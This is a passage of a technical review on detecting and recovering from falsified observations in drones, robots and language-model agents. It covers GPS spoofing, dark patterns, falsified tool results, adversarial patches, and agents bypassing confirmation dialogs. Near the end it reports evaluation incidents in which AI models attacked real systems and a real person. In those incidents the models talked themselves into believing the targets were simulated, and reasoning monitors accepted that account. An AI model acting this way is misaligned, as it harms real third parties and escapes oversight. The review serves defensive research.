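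An attacker can deliberately cause operators to switch off a safety system. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 faced attacks on the systems that warn of other aircraft, warn of nearby ground and guide the aircraft to the runway. In the first attack, the pilots could receive up to ten alerts about aircraft that did not exist. In each attack, at least a third of the pilots switched the affected system off. The experiment did not involve satellite navigation or a realism check, but an attacker could use the same tactic against one by triggering alarms until the operators disabled the check, and only then beginning to steer the drone.

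Gontar and colleagues ran a simulator experiment comparing pilots who experienced a cyber-attack with pilots who did not. Those under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the aircraft's systems, paid less attention to their basic flying instruments, and flew worse. A warning that the aircraft might be under attack seemed to reduce several of these effects, so telling a supervisor about a suspected attack can help even before anyone has confirmed it.

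Too much trust is also a problem. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft. The three scenarios altered the displayed route, speed or both without sounding an alarm. On the first flight, the moving map still showed the aircraft's true path because the simulator could not falsify it, so a student could have discovered the deception by comparing the map with the main display.

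The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, and all of them appeared to suspect an instrument or radio failure first. They spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on the main flight display and related readings. The less experienced students often kept trusting GPS despite visible inconsistencies. A failed instrument was a reasonable guess in the two scenarios with a false airspeed, because aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, not satellites. But that guess could lead to the wrong response, since a pilot who blames one instrument may keep trusting others that depend on the same false signal.

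Beginners responded in 52 seconds on average, students with a private licence or instrument rating in 47, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating in 42. Durieux and colleagues report a highly significant effect of experience, but their test does not support it. Their statistic, 221.90, comes from comparing the level numbers (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times. The trend is plausible, but with seven to 14 students at each level it needs a proper test. The measures of attention and bias are also rough, because the researchers timed the students' eye movements with a stopwatch and a single analyst judged the signs of bias.

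These were student pilots with no air traffic controller to help them, and working crews may be more alert to spoofing. A workgroup report hosted by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) includes a survey of almost 2,000 flight crew members, about 70 per cent of whom rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. But concerned crews may still fail to recognize spoofing, and the systems that assist them may use the same false position. The pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) gives the example of runway overrun warnings, which manipulated satellite data can make unreliable. Pilots may then ignore a valid warning or make the wrong decision.

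### Delay

A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 700 metres in the 46.7 seconds that the student pilots took to respond, and a robot that acts 50 times a second would take more than 2,300 actions. Human review therefore suits an agent that can wait safely for an answer, such as a drone with enough battery to hover or a warehouse robot that can stand still. Human review can't prevent an attack that needs only one false observation to do damage, like the minimum-norm attack in the lava world.

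Planning a drone's route so that people can check its location easily may not help if they are rushed. Elfar and colleagues showed participants a target location and two places where an attacked drone might end up, one from a route planned for easy human checking and the other from the shortest route. Participants chose the place they were less likely to confuse with the target. Those with enough time tended to choose the place from the easy-to-check route. Those under tight time limits showed no clear preference, and said they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to examine the lower one.

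However, participants in the drone simulator who spent longer on their checks made more mistakes, perhaps because they took longer when they were unsure. Increasing the number of drones from three to six did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the checks, but it roughly tripled the damage the drones suffered in danger zones. Requests for help may therefore harm the operator's other work.

### When the agent should ask

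Asking a fallible person can make decisions worse if the agent has little reason for suspicion. The trusted checkpoint in the one-step example always gave the right answer, but a person doesn't. Suppose the agent instead asks someone who has an independent view and is as accurate as the drone operators, and ignores its sensor whenever that person reports an attack. With the same rewards as before (1 or 1/6 for trusting the sensor, 2/3 for ignoring it) and an attack probability of q, the agent earns an average of

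(1 − q)(0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 2/3) + q(0.78 × 2/3 + 0.22 × 1/6) ≈ 0.95 − 0.39q

The agent earns more by asking only if q is between about 12 and 72 per cent, even if there is no penalty for using the person's time. Below 12 per cent, the person's false alarms do more harm than catching attacks prevents. Above 72 per cent, the agent should ignore the sensor whatever the person reports. The exact limits depend on the rewards, but as with the checkpoint, asking is most useful when the agent is uncertain, not after every weak alarm.

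It also matters where the agent asks. Elfar and colleagues developed a method that plans a drone's route and the operator's checks together:

1. The designer divides the map into squares. At each move the drone chooses a direction, and the attacker may turn it slightly. If the drone intends to fly north, for example, it may actually fly north-east or north-west. A bigger change would be easy for an automatic check to detect.
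2. A learned model predicts how likely an operator is to judge each combination of true and reported position correctly. Elfar and colleagues trained it on a survey in which people rated how similar 100 pairs of locations looked.
3. A planning program searches for the route and the moment of checking that give the drone the best chance of avoiding danger zones, reaching its next checkpoint and getting a correct answer, whatever the attacker does.
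4. After a successful check, the drone corrects its position and plans the next part of the flight.

The drone can then ask for help when it is over a distinctive road junction instead of over fields that all look alike. The designer can also limit the number of requests to avoid overloading the operator.

Elfar and colleagues tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid. The longer the drone waited before asking, the lower the accuracy it could count on, probably because the attacker had more time to take it somewhere that resembled the reported position. But frequent checks take up more of the operator's time. Against the worst possible attacker, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target.

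Building the model took about three seconds for three moves but an hour and a half for eight, so a company would probably have to plan most checks before take-off. The method also assumes that accuracy doesn't depend on the operator's skill, workload or number of checks already done.

The wording of the request matters too. Gontar and colleagues draw on a model of how people detect deception, in which people must consider an attack as a possible explanation before they can recognise one. The student pilots who first suspected a broken instrument fit this model. A drone that reports "position uncertain" could lead its operator to make the same mistake. A better request would state that the position may be false, show the camera picture beside the map and offer a few clear responses. Mentioning an attack may make people more suspicious of normal pictures, so the designer should measure false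 alarms using the wording operators will see in service.

### Using an AI reviewer instead

Another AI model could answer much faster than a person and would not get tired. But like a person, it can't detect a perfect illusory attack if it receives only observations the attacker controls. It may also be vulnerable to neural attacks, which people resist, so it should use a different network from the agent's policy, as a world-model detector should.

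As with human reviewers, a second source of information is likely to matter more than the choice of reviewer. A program can also compare a drone's camera footage with its reported position. *VISAS* (Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici, 2022) proposes a method that detects GPS spoofing in real time by collecting video frames with their GPS locations and calculating how the frames correlate. A company could run this comparison throughout every flight and ask an operator only about cases the program can't settle.

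## Checks for agents built on language models

Many newer agents interpret their observations with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and often images. Some operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. Others call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and act on the results. In some robots, a *vision-language-action model* turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements. Anyone who can falsify the screen, the tool result or the scene can steer these agents, much as a spoofer steers a drone.

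The false reports discussed here misrepresent the state of the world, for example by showing a wrong price or mislabeling a button. *Prompt injection* is a different attack, in which someone hides commands in a web page or document for the agent to obey. A filter that looks for such commands won't catch a wrong price or a mislabeled button.

### Expectations without a transition function

Unlike a world-model detector, a language-model agent usually does not explicitly predict its next observation. It may have learned that a shopping basket should contain the item it just added, but that expectation stays implicit in the network unless something makes the agent write it down.

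The observations of an agent built on a language model are open-ended. An altimeter produces one number, while a web agent's next screen could show a cookie notice, a redesigned checkout page or a request to log in again. Surprising screens are often genuine, so an agent that rejected every surprise would get little done. *Don't Click That* (2026), a paper on teaching web agents to resist deceptive elements, includes the advice to close any pop-up as soon as it appears. That gets rid of many traps, but it would also close a bank's request to confirm a payment.

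These agents instead have broad general knowledge. An agent trained on text about German politics doesn't need a recording of clean search results to recognize that "11" can't be the chancellor's name. The experiments below test how often agents use that knowledge.

### Deceptive windows and buttons

Fake pop-ups are an early example of deceptive input to these agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a study in which agents clicked 86 per cent of the time, on average, on pop-ups that a person would dismiss, which cut their task success by 47 per cent. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) delivers its fake pop-ups through advertising banners, so an attacker may not need to control the page.

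Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested six agents on 700 web tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Each agent attempted every task ten times. Each task contained a *dark pattern*, an interface designed to manipulate its users. Some dark patterns only make an action tedious, but others give false information, such as an invented countdown.

On the 600 tasks built for the study, the traps worked on the agents in 60 to 79 per cent of attempts, compared with 31 per cent for people. Without the traps, the agents completed at least 98.7 per cent of the tasks and never took the unwanted action. Claims about what other customers were doing, which may be invented, worked on the agents in 60 to 94 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent for people.

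Greater capability did not make the models harder to deceive. As Qwen-2.5-VL grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the traps' success rate rose from 38.5 to 73.7 per cent. Part of that increase may be because the larger model also completed more tasks and so probably reached more of the traps. More time to reason made another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, easier to deceive. With a short reasoning limit, it dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the advertisement as a sign of the product's quality and bought the advertised one.

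The models in these agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the weakness remains. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) shows that decoy icons in a screenshot drew clicks away from the correct target in models including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Cuvin and colleagues also tested two defences on four of the agents. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions reduced the traps' success rate by 12 per cent on average. Adding a second model that checked each screenshot and flagged any traps it found to the agent reduced the rate by 28.6 per cent. Without a defence, about 75 per cent of the traps worked, so roughly half still worked with the second model. Task success rose from 23.4 per cent without a defence to 42.6 per cent with the added instructions and 58.3 per cent with the second model.

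The second model has to read every screen, which adds as many as 15 calls to a 15-step task. These results also cover only pages with traps. On clean pages the agents already succeed almost every time, so warnings there can only interfere, and a designer should measure how often they do.

### Falsified tool results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from three tools. The models answered 418 factual questions with a web search, summarised documents with a second language model, and solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code runner. The researchers changed only the part of each result that mattered, for example by naming a former chancellor as the current one.

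The models repeated plausible falsehoods in 68 per cent of search runs, 40 per cent of summaries and 36 per cent of calculations. Some of this is reasonable, because an agent uses a tool to find out what it doesn't know. But for items that the same model had answered correctly without the tool, the rates were still 56, 27 and 34 per cent. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the falsehoods overall, and 33 to 40 per cent on questions they had answered correctly by themselves.

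Six models adopted a wrong calculation 40 per cent of the time when it came from the code runner, but only 2 per cent of the time when the user supplied the same calculation. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as access to the tool. Even so, the models could evidently check the arithmetic but seldom did when a tool had produced it.

In many runs the agent noticed the problem and reported the false result anyway. Two of the models show their full reasoning. When they gave the false number as their answer to a calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and contained the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Across all the models, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

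The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, recorded just after the first code result. The classifiers separated correct from false results almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. This signal is the closest thing in these agents to a residual. But the classifiers learned from examples of this falsification, so they may miss others.

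Six models then received one of three extra instructions. The table shows, in per cent, their accuracy when the tool returned true information and the share of falsehoods they adopted when it returned false information.

| Extra instruction | Search: accuracy | Search: adopted | Summaries: accuracy | Summaries: adopted | Code: accuracy | Code: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 | 68.1 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 40.2 |
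| Compare with own knowledge | 90.9 | 67.6 | 63.7 | 29.3 | 100.0 | 31.2 |
| Verify with more tool calls | 94.2 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 35.2 | 99.9 | 30.4 |
| Report conflicts | 93.3 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 38.0 | 99.9 | 38.6 |

In search, the instruction to compare lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when results were honest and reduced adoption of false results by 7.8 points. If both kinds of error matter equally, the instruction helps overall only when more than about 30 per cent of searches return false results. The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy, although the additional calls take time and money.

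Verification helped so little in search partly because agents checked results with the same search tool that had returned them. Each question had one fixed false answer, so a second search returned the same answer.

Labelling false search results as "Low" reliability reduced their adoption only from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent, and someone has to know which results deserve the label. The most effective retraining of the models reduced adoption by 4.7 points but also lowered accuracy with honest results by 1.7 points.

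An agent may do better without a tool that persistently returns false results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received misleading results with matched agents that received no results, and found that the misled agents could perform worse. The one-step example showed the same effect with a sensor under attack.

### Tools that fail without an attacker

Ordinary tool faults also lead agents to report false information. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine types of fault into 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26 per cent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Incomplete data caused the most trouble, but when a tool refused a request outright, the agent usually reported that it had failed.

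*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern. The agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, mostly when nothing in the tool's response marked it as a failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state to the instructions cut the rate about tenfold. This works well against faults, but an attacker can send false data marked as a success.

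Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the agent's work against the structured output of its tools and prompts it to correct mistakes. The monitor raised the share of correct recoveries from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. But it treats the tool output as true, so if an attacker had falsified that output, the monitor could push an agent with the right answer towards the wrong one.

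### Independent reads and confirmation

A second check helps if it uses a different source of information from the first. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a test that asked OpenAI's Operator to open a blog and summarise the latest post. The button labelled "Enter the blog" lay exactly over a hidden form on another site, and Operator's click triggered a simulated payment. The screenshot showed no sign of the form, so a second model looking at it would have found nothing wrong. A program that queried the browser for the element that would receive the click could have detected the hidden form.

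Signing a tool's output, like signing a sensor's, does not show that the content is true. A search engine can sign a result that repeats a false claim from a web page.

A designer can also have the agent write down, before each important click, what the next screen should show, for example one bouquet for $30 with standard delivery. A separate program then compares the note with the actual order. This would flag an added vase or preselected premium delivery, but not a new page layout. It can't detect a false price that was already on the screen when the agent wrote its note.

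Checking only before irreversible steps, such as a payment, avoids most of the calls needed to check every screen. The agent can ask a person to confirm the step, but it must not control the confirmation. The survey of agentic security reports that agents bypassed confirmation dialogs when someone presented the request as an accessibility need. Splitting a sensitive action into several small steps also prevented the check from appearing.

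### Robots shown altered scenes

Researchers have deceived vision-language-action models with printed pictures and decorated objects. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested an 18-centimetre square patch in the workspace of a real robot arm controlled by the model OpenVLA-7B. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a sphere with a specially designed surface to reduce the average success of two other models by 31 to 40 per cent.

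Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that patches made without access to OpenVLA's internals had a success rate of 79 to 86 per cent on a standard set of simulated tasks. The attack does not account for all of this, since the same measure was 23.5 per cent with no patch and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary one.

Like a phantom object, the patch is really in the scene, so protecting the camera's link to the robot would not help. Comparing successive images may not help much either, because a printed patch obeys the laws of physics and should cause large prediction errors in a world model mainly when it first comes into view.

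The robot's behaviour could be more revealing. In one demonstration, a real robot arm moved to the attacker's chosen position, stayed there while the patch was in view, and resumed its task when someone removed the patch. Comparing the arm's progress with its normal progress on the task could detect such a halt, although an attacker could choose a less conspicuous action.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defence effectively reduces the damage from its own patches. But the simple defences tried against the method behind the 18-centimetre patch did not stop it, so a designer should test any defence against patches made to defeat that defence.

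### Mistaking a real environment for a test

An agent can also do the opposite and mistake genuine observations for false ones. For example, it may attack a real company that it believes is part of an exercise.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers measure it because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes suspicion caused by an unusual task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. More realistic simulation can reduce only the second kind.

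Agents notice some clues that would be useful in a realism check. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after a simulated habitat noticed equipment readings of zero, timestamps that counted up from zero and placeholder names for the crew. After the researchers corrected these, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports. Zero readings alone don't prove that an environment is simulated, since real equipment also reads zero before anyone switches it on.

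Models can also miss obvious clues. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), the models' reasoning on hazardous tasks suggested that they suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes, but in only 6 per cent of episodes in which the model controlled the robot continuously. The models rarely mentioned that the environment was a simulation, even though the camera images did not look like photographs.

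False alarms also occur in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests mostly when users were trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments. Those mistakes are probably harmless, but an agent that can break into computers can do real damage if it mistakes a real system for a test.

#### What the models wrote about their surroundings

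In 2026, several models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's computers. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in its reasoning, it noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and partly because the date was in 2026, though both the certificates and the date were genuine. Anything newer than a model's training data can look wrong to it.

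Anthropic first wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew that claim and described Mythos 5's reasoning as biased. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the same model each tool result from the incident without its context, the copies judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions.

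Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model said more than what it did. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, clearer evidence raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

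A second, unreleased model used about 50,000 tokens on its own realism checks. It found that security certificates were genuine, but that a public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of replays. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

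A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The realism check worked but was not enough, because an agent also has to establish whether it has permission.

In an incident at AISI, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a real software project and called the people involved "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay of the incident with simulated tools. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. The model then usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when it resumed the task. It still attacked in 3 of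 25 runs when the researchers added a section telling it not to. Asking an agent whether a situation is real is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the others. Every result was simulated, so the 89 per cent is a detection rate. The exercises did not measure how often Astra would call real tool results fabricated.

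#### Acting under doubt

An agent can have good reason to hold back even when it isn't sure that its surroundings are real. Suppose harming a real company is 100 times as bad as solving the exercise is good. The agent should then continue only if the chance that the target is real is below about 1 per cent. Anthropic's researchers once asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2 per cent or less. The first estimate was a clear reason to stop, and Mythos 5 offered no new evidence for the second.

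A second model that monitors an agent by reading its reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. When Anthropic tested such monitors on the incidents, it found they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor needs its own evidence from a trusted channel, such as a record of network connections that the agent can't edit.

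## Responding to an alarm and testing the whole defence

After an alarm, a drone has to choose its next action even though any of its readings could be false. It can stop, slow down, ignore the suspect sensor, run for a while on its world model's predictions, switch to a more cautious policy or call a human. Each of these is safe only in some situations, so a designer has to test the response as well as the detector.

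### Choosing a contingency action

Stopping suits a machine that is stable at rest, such as a warehouse robot. A delivery drone can hover, but hovering drains its battery and depends on sensors. If it uses satellite navigation to stay in place and a spoofer slowly shifts the reported position, it will fly the other way to correct a movement that never happened. An aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, and is then in the path of the traffic behind it.

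Many drones land automatically when something fails. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) point out that a drone under attack may land somewhere dangerous, or the attacker may capture it.

Slowing down does little harm if the alarm is false, so it is a suitable response to a weak alarm. Student pilots took 46.7 seconds to respond to spoofing. In that time, a drone would cover about 700 metres at 15 metres a second, but only about 230 metres at 5 metres a second. But if the attacker is falsifying the speed reading, the drone may not slow down at all.

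The agent can safely ignore a sensor only if it knows which one is false and can manage with the others. It can also run on predictions, which don't require true readings of the falsified quantity, but the error grows with time. A cautious policy can keep the drone higher and further from buildings, which leaves more room for error in its estimated position. Calling a human takes so long that the agent needs another safe action while it waits.

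A designer can combine these actions. A weak alarm might make the drone slow down and compare its sensors, and a strong one might make it ignore the suspect sensor. The drone would land only if the remaining sensors could not keep it flying safely, and it would use a site the designer had checked in advance.

### Attackers who want to cause an alarm

Suppose a drone lands immediately after every alarm. A thief who wants its parcel can wait until it is over a quiet field, then send a false signal that makes its position appear to jump. The jump can be crude, because the thief wants to trigger the alarm. A more sensitive detector makes this attack more reliable. An attacker could make a car brake hard on a motorway in the same way.

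The response therefore has to be acceptable whenever an attacker chooses to trigger it. Flying on with the remaining sensors is often better than landing, because the attacker could steal the drone once it lands. If the drone has to land, it can choose among several sites so that the attacker can't predict which one.

### Continuing without the attacked sensors

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues built a recovery method called DeLorean for drones and ground rovers. It works like this:

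1. While there is no alarm, the vehicle saves its estimated position, speed and orientation in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds.
2. When a detector raises an alarm, the vehicle discards the current window, which may contain false readings, and goes back to the window before it.
3. A diagnosis program examines how much each quantity has changed between recent readings. If two successive changes exceed the normal limit, it blames the sensor that measures that quantity.
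4. A model of the vehicle's motion replaces the readings of the blamed sensors. It starts from the last saved state and applies the commands the vehicle has sent since. The other sensors stay in use.
5. A recovery controller steers by this combined estimate until the detector no longer reports an attack.

In one test, a real drone had to climb to 10 metres, fly straight ahead and land. The researchers falsified its GPS and accelerometer readings for 25 seconds during take-off and 20 seconds during landing. DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its planned path during the first attack, and the drone landed at its destination with a delay of 2.5 per cent. In a similar test, an earlier method that ignores every sensor after an alarm let the drone climb to 18 metres, because it could not detect that the drone had already reached 10. The drone then landed 15 metres from its target.

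The table compares DeLorean with three earlier methods in simulation. SSR and PID-Piper use a model to correct readings or commands, and LQR-O ignores every sensor. Each figure is the percentage of missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination.

| Types of sensor attacked | SSR | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
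| 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

When all five sensor types are attacked, DeLorean has no true readings left and does the same as LQR-O. In tests on three real drones and a rover, it succeeded in every mission when up to three types were attacked and in 80 per cent of missions when all five were. None of the vehicles crashed.

#### How long recovery can last

These tests assume that the attacker's transmitters reach 200 metres. A drone that flies straight over such a transmitter at 15 metres a second is in range for about 27 seconds. Military spoofing like that reported in the Persian Gulf covers much larger areas.

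The accelerometer error used earlier (0.01 metres per second squared) would put the estimated position off by about 3 metres after 25 seconds, and by the whole 10-metre tolerance after 45. Running on predictions can get a drone out of a small spoofed area or to a nearby landing site, but it can't replace satellite navigation for the rest of a long route.

Recovery also raised battery consumption in the real vehicles by 14 to 22 per cent, so a drone needs to take off with enough reserve for it.

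#### Needless and contaminated recoveries

Dash and colleagues also simulated a wind of 15 kilometres an hour with no attack. Using only the existing detectors to diagnose which sensors were under attack caused needless recoveries in 15 to 20 per cent of flights. DeLorean's diagnosis reduced this to 5 per cent, which was one flight in 20. Needless recoveries delayed missions by more than 10 per cent with the other diagnosis methods, but by about 1 per cent with DeLorean.

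A less disruptive response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. If each of the delivery company's 30 daily false alarms delayed a 20-minute flight by 1 per cent, the total delay would be six minutes a day. A ten-minute stop for each alarm would bring the total to five hours.

However, a second check that rejects false alarms may also reject real ones. On the drone in the take-off test, the diagnosis program's limit for position was between 3.4 and 5.2 metres, depending on direction. The false GPS positions in the main tests were off by 5 to 50 metres. Under the published rule, an attack that moved the position more gradually could trigger the detector without the program identifying the GPS as the cause.

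The saved states also have to be free of false readings. A constant GPS error took up to 15 to 18 seconds to detect, which is why the windows are that long. The researchers then tried three attacks designed to last longer. The detector caught a random error within one window but missed a gradually growing error and an intermittent one, and both contaminated the saved states. The growing error moved a simulated drone 3.28 metres off its path, and the intermittent one 2.1 metres. DeLorean recovered both times because the contamination was small. All three attacks used fixed patterns, and a search for the most harmful pattern might find a worse one.

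### Recovery that follows the mission's rules

A drone can reach its destination and still endanger people on the way. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) reports two attacks on a simulated drone that used an earlier recovery method. The method prevented a crash in both cases, but false GPS readings took the drone out of its permitted area, and false gyroscope readings made it sink to 15 metres when its rules required at least 25.

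SpecGuard is a separate recovery policy that takes control after an alarm. It learns to follow 12 rules, such as staying 5 metres away from obstacles and inside a permitted area. During training, its reward depends on how close the vehicle is to breaking each rule. Even without an attack, a simpler reward that recorded only whether the vehicle had broken a rule led to violations in about 25 per cent of cases, while the graded reward led to none.

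Training against every possible false reading would take too long, so SpecGuard reconstructs the vehicle's state with a motion model, as DeLorean does, and trains the policy to cope with the smaller errors that remain.

In simulations with sudden, large falsifications, SpecGuard recovered in 92.1 per cent of missions, compared with 37.5 to 46 per cent for five earlier methods. Against attacks designed to avoid detection, it recovered in 90.4 per cent. It still broke some of its rules, but never the ones on collisions and permitted areas. At least 81 per cent of the earlier methods' failed recoveries ended in a collision, but none of SpecGuard's did.

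DeLorean, one of the five earlier methods, scored about 46 per cent in the SpecGuard tests but averaged 94 per cent in its own evaluation. The SpecGuard tests included obstacles and allowed a final error of only 5 metres, while DeLorean's had no obstacles and allowed 10 metres. A published recovery rate therefore poorly predicts how a method will do on a different route.

Dash and colleagues also trained a version of SpecGuard that controls the vehicle all the time. It needed about 20 hours of training instead of five and took three times as long to recover. These results support keeping the ordinary policy for normal operation and training a separate one for emergencies.

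On real vehicles, SpecGuard succeeded in 18 of 20 drone missions and all 20 rover missions, each lasting one to three minutes. These samples are so small that even the rover's result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

The evaluations of SpecGuard and DeLorean both simulated attacks by adding errors to sensor readings in software. SpecGuard's evaluation covered only attacks on one type of sensor at a time, and neither evaluation included an illusory attack. A perfect illusory attack would not trigger SpecGuard to take over.

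### Policies that tolerate false observations

A robust policy is meant to keep working under attack without having to detect it. The random noise in randomised smoothing does this by limiting how much a false observation can change the policy's choice. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts the observation by a distance B, the probability of any action changes by at most

2Φ(B / 2σ) − 1

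where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.2, a shift of 0.05 can change the probability by at most 10 percentage points, and a shift of 0.2 by at most 38. More noise lowers these limits but also hides genuine differences between observations.

Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA, a form of adversarial training, together with their learned attacker. The agent and the attacker train in turns, each against the latest version of the other. The agent adapts to the attacks it faces in training, but another attacker may use different ones.

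*Belief-based* methods keep track of every possible state of the world that fits the observations. Suppose a drone's reported distance to a wall can be wrong by up to 5 metres. A reading of 20 metres means the true distance is between 15 and 25. After the drone moves 4 metres closer, the distance should be between 11 and 21. If the next reading is 12, the distance must also be between 7 and 17. Only distances from 11 to 17 metres fit both readings, so a cautious drone acts as if the wall were 11 metres away.

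If the next reading were 30 metres, no true distance would fit, which would show that at least one of the drone's assumptions was false. The method therefore also works as a detector, but it depends on the 5-metre limit, because if the falsification were unlimited, the readings could fit any true distance.

#### What smoothing achieved

The published version of *Illusory Attacks* gives these scores, in per cent, for attacks on undefended and defended agents. Higher scores mean more damage.

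| Attack | Budget | No defence | Smoothing | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNP | 0.05 | 3 | 64 | – |
| SA-MDP | 0.05 | 85 | 50 | 75 |
| MNP | 0.2 | 97 | 97 | – |
| SA-MDP | 0.2 | 87 | 72 | 79 |

The 2023 preprint gives 62 instead of 72 per cent for SA-MDP against smoothing at the larger budget. It also reports that smoothing reduced the illusory attack's score only from 67 to 59 per cent.

The table doesn't support the published text's claim of a 61 per cent average improvement from smoothing at the smaller budget. Smoothing reduced SA-MDP's score by 35 points, but MNP's score rose by 61 points, so the reported improvement is apparently an increase in damage.

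The rewards in the preprint may explain why this happened. The next table compares the victim's reward under three attacks. SA-MDP and the learned illusory attack each had a budget of 0.2.

| Task | SA-MDP, no smoothing | Illusory, no smoothing | Perfect illusory, no smoothing | SA-MDP, smoothing | Illusory, smoothing | Perfect illusory, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.3 | 9.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
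| HalfCheetah | −1,643.8 | −178.9 | 5.9 | −36.8 | −31.0 | −33.8 |
| Hopper | −761.5 | −157.5 | 679.2 | 255.1 | 238.2 | 239.3 |

The running and hopping robots' rewards depended heavily on the attack without smoothing, but with it each robot earned almost the same reward under all three attacks. Most likely, the added noise stopped the robots from working properly whatever the attacker did. Smoothing looks like a good defence against SA-MDP because a robot that barely moves can't run backwards, but under the perfect illusory attack it reduced the hopping robot's reward by almost two-thirds.

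Adversarial training similarly reduced reward in that task. Under the perfect illusory attack, the two adversarially trained hopping robots earned 60 and 79 points, far below the undefended robot's 679. Before choosing a robust policy, a designer should measure its reward without an attack, because an attack can't reduce reward much if the policy always performs poorly.

### Combining damage and detection in one score

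Robustness and detection both reduce an attacker's success. Because Franzmeyer and colleagues count every detected attack as a complete failure, their adjusted score combines the two. On average, it is roughly

adjusted score = attack score × (1 − detection rate)

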